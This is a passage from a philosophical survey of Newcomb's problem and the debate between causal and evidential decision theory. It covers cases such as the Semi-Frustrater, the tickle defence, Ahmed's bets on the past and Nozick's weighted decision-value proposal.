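In their main example, the Semi-Frustrater, you may press a white button or a black one, with either hand. Each button gives you the contents of a box of the same colour. One box contains $100 and the other is empty. Yesterday a predictor guessed which button you would press and put the money in the other box. You get an extra $5 for using your right hand. But the predictor scanned only half of your brain, and is right 90% of the time about right-handed presses and only 50% of the time about left-handed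 ones.

| | $100 in the white box | $100 in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 |

You cannot influence where the money is, and pressing any button with your right hand pays $5 more in both columns than pressing it with your left. Each left-handed press is therefore causally dominated, and a right-handed press always has the highest causal expected utility. Yet people who use their right hand get $15 on average, while people who use their left get $50. Spencer and Wells think you should use your left hand.

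This sounds like the one-boxer's argument that one-boxers end up richer. Spencer and Wells reply that one-boxers are richer because they choose in rooms that contain more money. In the Semi-Frustrater, everyone chooses in a room containing $105, so Spencer and Wells conclude that right-handers are poorer because they choose badly.

They put more weight on whether the agent can be guided by the value she is trying to maximise. If you settle on pressing white with your right hand, you should expect the $100 to be in the black box, so pressing black looks better. If you settle on black, white looks better. So you can't be confident of what you will do and also confident that it has the highest causal expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, deciding to take both boxes gives you no reason to think that taking one would have paid more.

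Their replacement argument for two-boxing starts from an act's *actual value*, the value of the outcome that would result from it. Usually nobody knows which act has the highest actual value. But Spencer and Wells hold that you must choose an act if you can know that it has the highest actual value and would still be able to know this after supposing that you perform it. Taking both boxes meets this condition, because you know that it yields $1,000 more than taking one, even though you don't know whether the total is $1,000 or $1,001,000. No act in the Semi-Frustrater meets the condition.

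The argument for two-boxing is persuasive, but the verdict on the Semi-Frustrater is harder to accept. Someone who presses white with her left hand knows, both before and after, that pressing white with her right would have paid $5 more. Spencer and Wells accept that she may knowingly pass up the extra $5, because she does not know which act is best overall. A firm believer in causal dominance will think that knowing of a better act is enough to rule out the worse one.

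Suppose the formula is amended so that an agent judges each act by the conditionals she would accept if she learned that she was performing it. The amended formula favours the left hand in the Semi-Frustrater, but it also favours one box in Newcomb's problem. Fusco points to a result of Gibbard and Harper's that explains both verdicts. If you actually do A, then "if I were to do A, S would obtain" is true exactly when S obtains. So P(A □→ S | A) = P(S|A), and the amended formula is Jeffrey's.

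Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (2025) defends causal decision theory against a companion case, the Frustrater. You may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor put all of it in the box it expected you not to take, or split it evenly if it predicted you would take the envelope. The causal expected utilities of the two boxes add up to 100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, and causal decision theory never recommends the envelope. Spencer and Wells think you should take the envelope.

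Solomon attributes this judgement to caution. He uses a theory of Lara Buchak's that values an act by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. For a cautious agent, the function might be the square of that chance. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and a 25% chance for each box, either box is worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25², or 31.25, which is less than the envelope's 40. Solomon takes no side on whether such caution is rational. If it is, causal decision theorists with suitable credences can take the envelope. If it is not, they can dismiss the intuition.

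This defence does not extend to the Semi-Frustrater. For a given button, using the right hand adds $5 to both possible outcomes without changing their probabilities, so it adds 5 to Buchak's quantity however cautious the agent is. A causal decision theorist who follows Solomon must still use her right hand. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer have since combined Newcomb's problem with the Frustrater to bring out how hard it is to defend both two-boxing and taking the envelope.

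Nozick's rule is less vulnerable to counterexamples than the general principle of causal dominance, because he considered only choices between two acts. The Semi-Frustrater works as a counterexample to the general principle because each left-handed press is worse than one alternative but not worse than all of them. Spencer and Wells accept that an ideal agent, who knows her own mind and makes no logical mistakes, must choose an act that causally dominates every other act. When there are only two acts, any act that causally dominates the other meets this condition.

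## The one-boxers' objections and the replies

The argument for taking both boxes has two premises: that the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the choice, and that it is irrational to choose a causally dominated act. Because there are only two acts to choose between, two-boxers need only the narrow version of the second premise that Spencer and Wells accept. A one-boxer has to reject one of the premises or argue that two-boxers use the wrong notion of independence.

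### Backtracking and the contents of the box

Gibbard and Harper's derivation holds the past fixed while varying the act, but English speakers do not always read conditionals that way. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. We can naturally say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten.

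Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, holds that the choice of boxes should be evaluated with backtracking counterfactuals, such as "if I took one box, the being would have foreseen it and the million would be there." If the predictor is 90% accurate, the agent gives that conditional a probability of 90%, and gives "if I took both, the million would be there" a probability of 10%. Stalnaker's formula then yields the same expected payoffs as Jeffrey's, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

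Dorst reaches a similar result from Gibbard and Harper's own definition of causal independence. On the standard account, "if A happened, S would obtain" is true when S obtains in the possible worlds nearest to ours in which A happens. Suppose the predictor is right in all the nearby worlds where the agent faces this choice. Then the million is there in the nearest worlds where she takes one box, but not in the nearest worlds where she takes both. So "if I took one box, the million would be there" is true and "if I took both, the million would be there" is false, which means that the million is not independent of her choice under the definition. Causal expected utility is then $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both.

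Dorst thinks we must suppose that the predictor is reliable across nearby worlds. If the agent believed it was wrong in many of them, she could hardly trust it, since for all she knows she lives in one of those. He also gives a counterexample to the definition of causal dependence that involves no predictor. Suppose today is your only chance ever to visit the zoo. If you go, it was true a year ago that you were a year away from going, and if you stay at home, it was not. The definition makes this fact about last year causally dependent on what you do today. Dorst concludes that if the predictor is reliable in this way, causal decision theorists must either give up the counterfactual formula or accept that it sometimes recommends taking one box. He leans towards accepting the recommendation.

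The zoo case reveals a fault in the definition. But being a year away from a visit is partly a fact about today, whereas whether a box contains money is not a fact about anyone's later choice. The first premise requires only that the money be causally independent of the choice in an intuitive sense, and Dorst grants that it is.

Two-boxers can also dispute which worlds are nearest. On Lewis's view, the nearest worlds where the agent acts differently match the actual world until shortly before the act. Then a tiny violation of the actual laws, such as one extra neuron firing, leads her to do something else. The prediction came earlier, so it is the same in those worlds as in ours, but it is wrong there. This need not reduce the agent's trust in the predictor, because she has no reason to think that such a violation is occurring in her own world.

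Two-boxers hold that decisions require a non-backtracking reading of counterfactuals because an agent wants to know what her act would change. A backtracking counterfactual describes what would have had to be true beforehand for her to act that way. On a backtracking reading, the son in Nozick's disease case could say that if he became an athlete, his father would have been the healthy man. A one-boxer who thinks this gives the son no reason to take up sport must explain why similar reasoning is a good reason to give up the $1,000.

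Timeless decision theory treats the prediction and the choice as results of the same computation, so the agent should decide as if she were determining both. *Can you control the past?* defends a related view with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs with the same inputs, where each can "control" what the other does without causing it.

### The tickle defence

Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain why they would follow dominance in his medical and family cases but not with the boxes. One answer is the "tickle" defence, named for an urge or preference that the agent notices in herself before she acts. If a gene or an inherited tendency works by producing such an urge, feeling the urge already gives her evidence that she has the gene or tendency, and the act adds none. Conditional expected utility then favours the dominant act too, as Nozick partly recognised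 in his note on the disease case. A one-boxer could therefore follow dominance in that case without appealing to causes, and still take one box.

This would separate the cases only if the choice of boxes remained evidence after the agent had examined her own mind, and a high success rate does not guarantee that. Suppose the being checks only whether people feel tempted by the extra $1,000, and predicts two-boxing for everyone who does. Half of all people feel tempted, 90% of the tempted take both boxes, and 90% of the rest take one. The being is then right 90% of the time. But a woman who notices that she is tempted knows that the opaque box is empty whatever she does, so she gets nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. Conditional expected utility therefore favours taking both. Someone who notices no temptation knows that the million is there and also does better by taking both.

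Eells, who developed the defence, thought that a rational agent's self-knowledge would generally have this effect. His version therefore doesn't help a one-boxer, because it also removes the conflict from Newcomb's problem.

A one-boxer has to stipulate that the being is just as accurate among people who share all the urges and preferences the agent can detect in herself. This is legitimate, but a two-boxer can add the same stipulation to the disease case. Suppose that among men who want an academic career exactly as much as the son does, 80% of those who choose it have the sick father, compared with 20% of those who choose athletics. The son's choice is then evidence about his father even given his preference, and Nozick's challenge returns. Nozick doubted that such a case could be made fully coherent. But if it can't, one-boxers need to show that the predictor they stipulate is coherent.

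### The argument from riches

A simpler objection to the second premise is that one-boxers end up with far more money on average. *Timeless Decision Theory* illustrates this with evidential decision theorists on holiday in the Caribbean while causal decision theorists are still struggling for tenure. One might ask why two-boxing earns so much less if it is the rational choice.

Two-boxers answer that the averages compare people who had different opportunities. Suppose a thousand people choose each way, and the predictor is right about 90% of each group. Of the one-boxers, 900 find the million in the opaque box and 100 find nothing. Of the two-boxers, 100 find the million there and 900 find nothing. Among the people whose opaque box held the million, those who took both boxes got $1,000 more than those who took one, and the same is true among the people whose opaque box was empty. One-boxers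 have the higher average because most of them chose when the two boxes already held $1,001,000 in total, whereas most two-boxers chose when the boxes held only $1,000.

This reply is a good defence of the act of taking both boxes, but it concedes that a disposition to take only one can be an advantage. In his 1991 lectures, Nozick imagined pills that would turn a person into a consistent follower of one theory or the other. A causal decision theorist who expects to face many Newcomb problems with large payoffs should take the pill that makes her maximise conditional expected utility, because future predictors will then fill her boxes. Someone who maximises conditional expected utility and expects many decisions like the disease case should take the other pill, since she can foresee that she would otherwise give up real benefits to avoid bad news. So the argument from riches gives a causal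 decision theorist a reason to become a one-boxer, but only before the being makes its prediction.

*Two-boxing is irrational* attacks the second premise without comparing people's winnings. Someone who has decided to take both boxes expects to get $1,000. She can't say her aim is to get the most money, because she still believes she will get $1 million if she takes one box. She also can't say her aim is to get more than nothing, because she expects to do that by taking one box too. Her only remaining aim is to get more than she *would* get if she took one box.

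According to the paper, an aim that is stated with a "would" justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it generates an aim that can be stated without one. For example, a businessman might want to do better than his rival would have done in his place. If he believes the rival would have made a million dollars, he acquires the ordinary aim of making more than a million, which rules out an easy deal worth $900,000. The two-boxer's comparison generates no such aim, so the paper concludes that she cannot justify her choice.

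A two-boxer could reject this principle. She could also reply that she does have an ordinary aim, to get the $1,000 in the first box, and that she will achieve it if she takes both boxes and fail if she takes only the second. The one-boxer will say that people care only how much money they get, not which box it comes from. But to show that she should focus on the total, he has to rely on what she expects to find in the second box if she leaves the $1,000, and they already disagree about whether that expectation should guide her.

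### Betting on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed gives a more troubling counterexample to causal dominance in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. An agent named Suzie believes that the distant past and the laws of nature together determine everything she does, but that she still acts freely. She must take one of two bets on the proposition P that the state of the world long ago, together with the actual laws, determined that she would now take Bet 2.

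| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. Suzie cannot influence the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, the date Ahmed picks. Nor would acting differently change the truth of P, because P concerns the *actual* laws even when we evaluate it in a world that departs from them. Bet 1 therefore causally dominates Bet 2. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Causal decision theory therefore recommends Bet 1, which she is certain to lose, over Bet 2, which she is certain to win.

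The example is harder for Nozick than the Semi-Frustrater because it has only two acts and neither influences the states, so his rule clearly applies. It is also harsher than Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer may, with luck, get $1,001,000. Suzie cannot win the $10, because P is true only if she takes Bet 2.

Some causal decision theorists reply that Suzie faces no real decision. Jordan Howard Sobel argued that she cannot consistently regard both bets as open to her. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that this would make every choice unreal if determinism is true. Joyce's more careful version of the reply applies only when the payoffs depend on facts that settle what the agent will do. Sandgren and Williamson answer him with a choice among three acts in which each of three possible states rules out just one act. Whichever state obtains,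 two acts remain, so the agent needs advice. Suppose one act would pay $100 in the state that rules it out and nothing in the other two. Choosing that act for the $100 would be absurd, however confident the agent was that this state obtained.

Sandgren and Williamson answer with an amended theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory. The agent first discards any combination of act and state that she knows would require a violation of the laws. For each act, she then rescales her probabilities for the remaining states to add up to 1, and uses them to calculate causal expected utility. Suzie discards the $10 win and the $10 loss, which leaves −$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In the usual Newcomb problem, where a wrong prediction breaks no law, she discards nothing and still takes both boxes.

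Sandgren and Williamson deny that their theory brings evidential reasoning back in. Suzie ignores the $10 because she knows that trying to win it is futile, not because taking Bet 1 would be bad news about P. The explanation is reasonable, but the theory is awkward when she is only 99% sure that the laws exclude an outcome. If only certainty counts, the slightest doubt switches her back to Bet 1, and if high confidence is enough, the theory needs a cutoff. Sandgren and Williamson leave both options open. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that their theory can recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. For example, an agent who is certain that the laws guarantee a correct prediction seems to have to discard the $1,001,000 and $0 outcomes, and then she should take one box.

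*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a reply from a defender of causal decision theory, does not share Ahmed's intuition and finds Bet 1 slightly more attractive, but regards bets on the laws themselves as a real challenge. Suppose you have strong evidence for a deterministic theory and want only to speak the truth when asked whether it is correct. Surely you should say yes. But McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard account of counterfactuals, if determinism holds and you had acted differently, either the distant past would have been different or something would have violated the laws. Lewis's version takes the second option. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, observe that causal decision theory then recommends denying Newtonian physics however confident you are that it is true. They blame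 the standard way of evaluating such counterfactuals and propose to change it.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, argues that no repair of this general kind can do everything two-boxers want. He argues that a theory that evaluates acts by supposing that the agent performs them cannot recommend both endorsing a well-supported deterministic theory and taking two boxes in every Newcomb problem. If he is right, causal decision theorists have to give up one of these judgements, though they probably thought both were safe.

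### Nozick's second thoughts

Nozick later became less sure of his restriction. In the 1991 lectures, which he reworked for his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*, he pointed out that philosophers had paid little attention to the $1,000 in the first box. If the dominance argument is correct, you should take both boxes even when the first contains only $1, but few people would. With a 99% accurate predictor and utility proportional to money, taking only the second box has the higher conditional expected utility as long as the first contains less than $980,000, but few people would happily leave $900,000 behind. Nozick concluded that nobody has complete confidence in the argument that decides the original problem for them.

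He proposed that an agent should give weight to both kinds of expected utility and choose the act with the greatest *decision-value*:

DV(A) = W₁ × (causal expected utility of A) + W₂ × (conditional expected utility of A).

Nozick held that both principles are legitimate and that each should be given weight, so the weights express more than uncertainty about which theory is right. He offered no way to set the weights, though he said he would welcome one.

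Under this formula, even a small weight on conditional expected utility overturns Nozick's original verdict that one should take both boxes. Let the two weights add up to 1, which Nozick did not require, and let the first box contain $X. With a 99% accurate predictor, two-boxing is better by X on the causal calculation, and one-boxing is better by 980,000 − X on the conditional one. Two-boxing therefore has the higher decision-value only if X is greater than 980,000 × W₂, where W₂ is the weight on conditional expected utility. Someone who weights the principles equally should take both boxes only if the first box contains more than $490,000. With the usual $1,000, she should take both only if W₂ is less than 1/980.

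Nozick also accepted that the son's choice of career should give some weight to what it indicates about his health, an idea he had thought absurd in 1969. This consequence is hard to accept, and the shifting verdicts do not require anyone to accept it. A causal decision theorist who gives a small probability to her choice somehow influencing the prediction will also take one box when the first contains only $1. If that probability is q, she switches when the first box contains $980,000 × q, which is the same formula with q in place of the weight on evidence. Her behaviour would look the same as that of someone who thought evidence about an unalterable past was a reason to act.

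In 1969, Nozick asked both sides to explain the error in their opponents' argument. He later reported Sobel's complaint that the dispute was less even than Nozick had made it seem, because only the causal theorists had tried to do this.

### Two notions of independence

Williamson has argued that the two sides are at a stalemate because they assume different notions of independence. Both can accept that an agent should not choose an act that does worse than another in every state, if the states are independent of her choice. A two-boxer counts the contents of the box as independent because, with the past held fixed, they would be the same whichever act she performed. A one-boxer who follows Horgan lets the past vary, finds that the contents would differ, and concludes that the dominance principle doesn't apply. Each reasons correctly from their own notion. Defining "independent" more carefully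 will not help, because they disagree about which notion should guide a choice.

Particular cases can still make one position harder to defend than the other. A one-boxer who thinks the son should choose the career he prefers has to explain why backtracking matters in Newcomb's problem but not in the son's case. The tickle defence does not explain the difference if both cases have the same stipulations. A two-boxer who thinks Suzie should take Bet 2 has to explain why she should ignore the $10 but still count the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Sandgren and Williamson do offer an explanation, that the laws rule out the $10, but it works only if the predictor could have been wrong.
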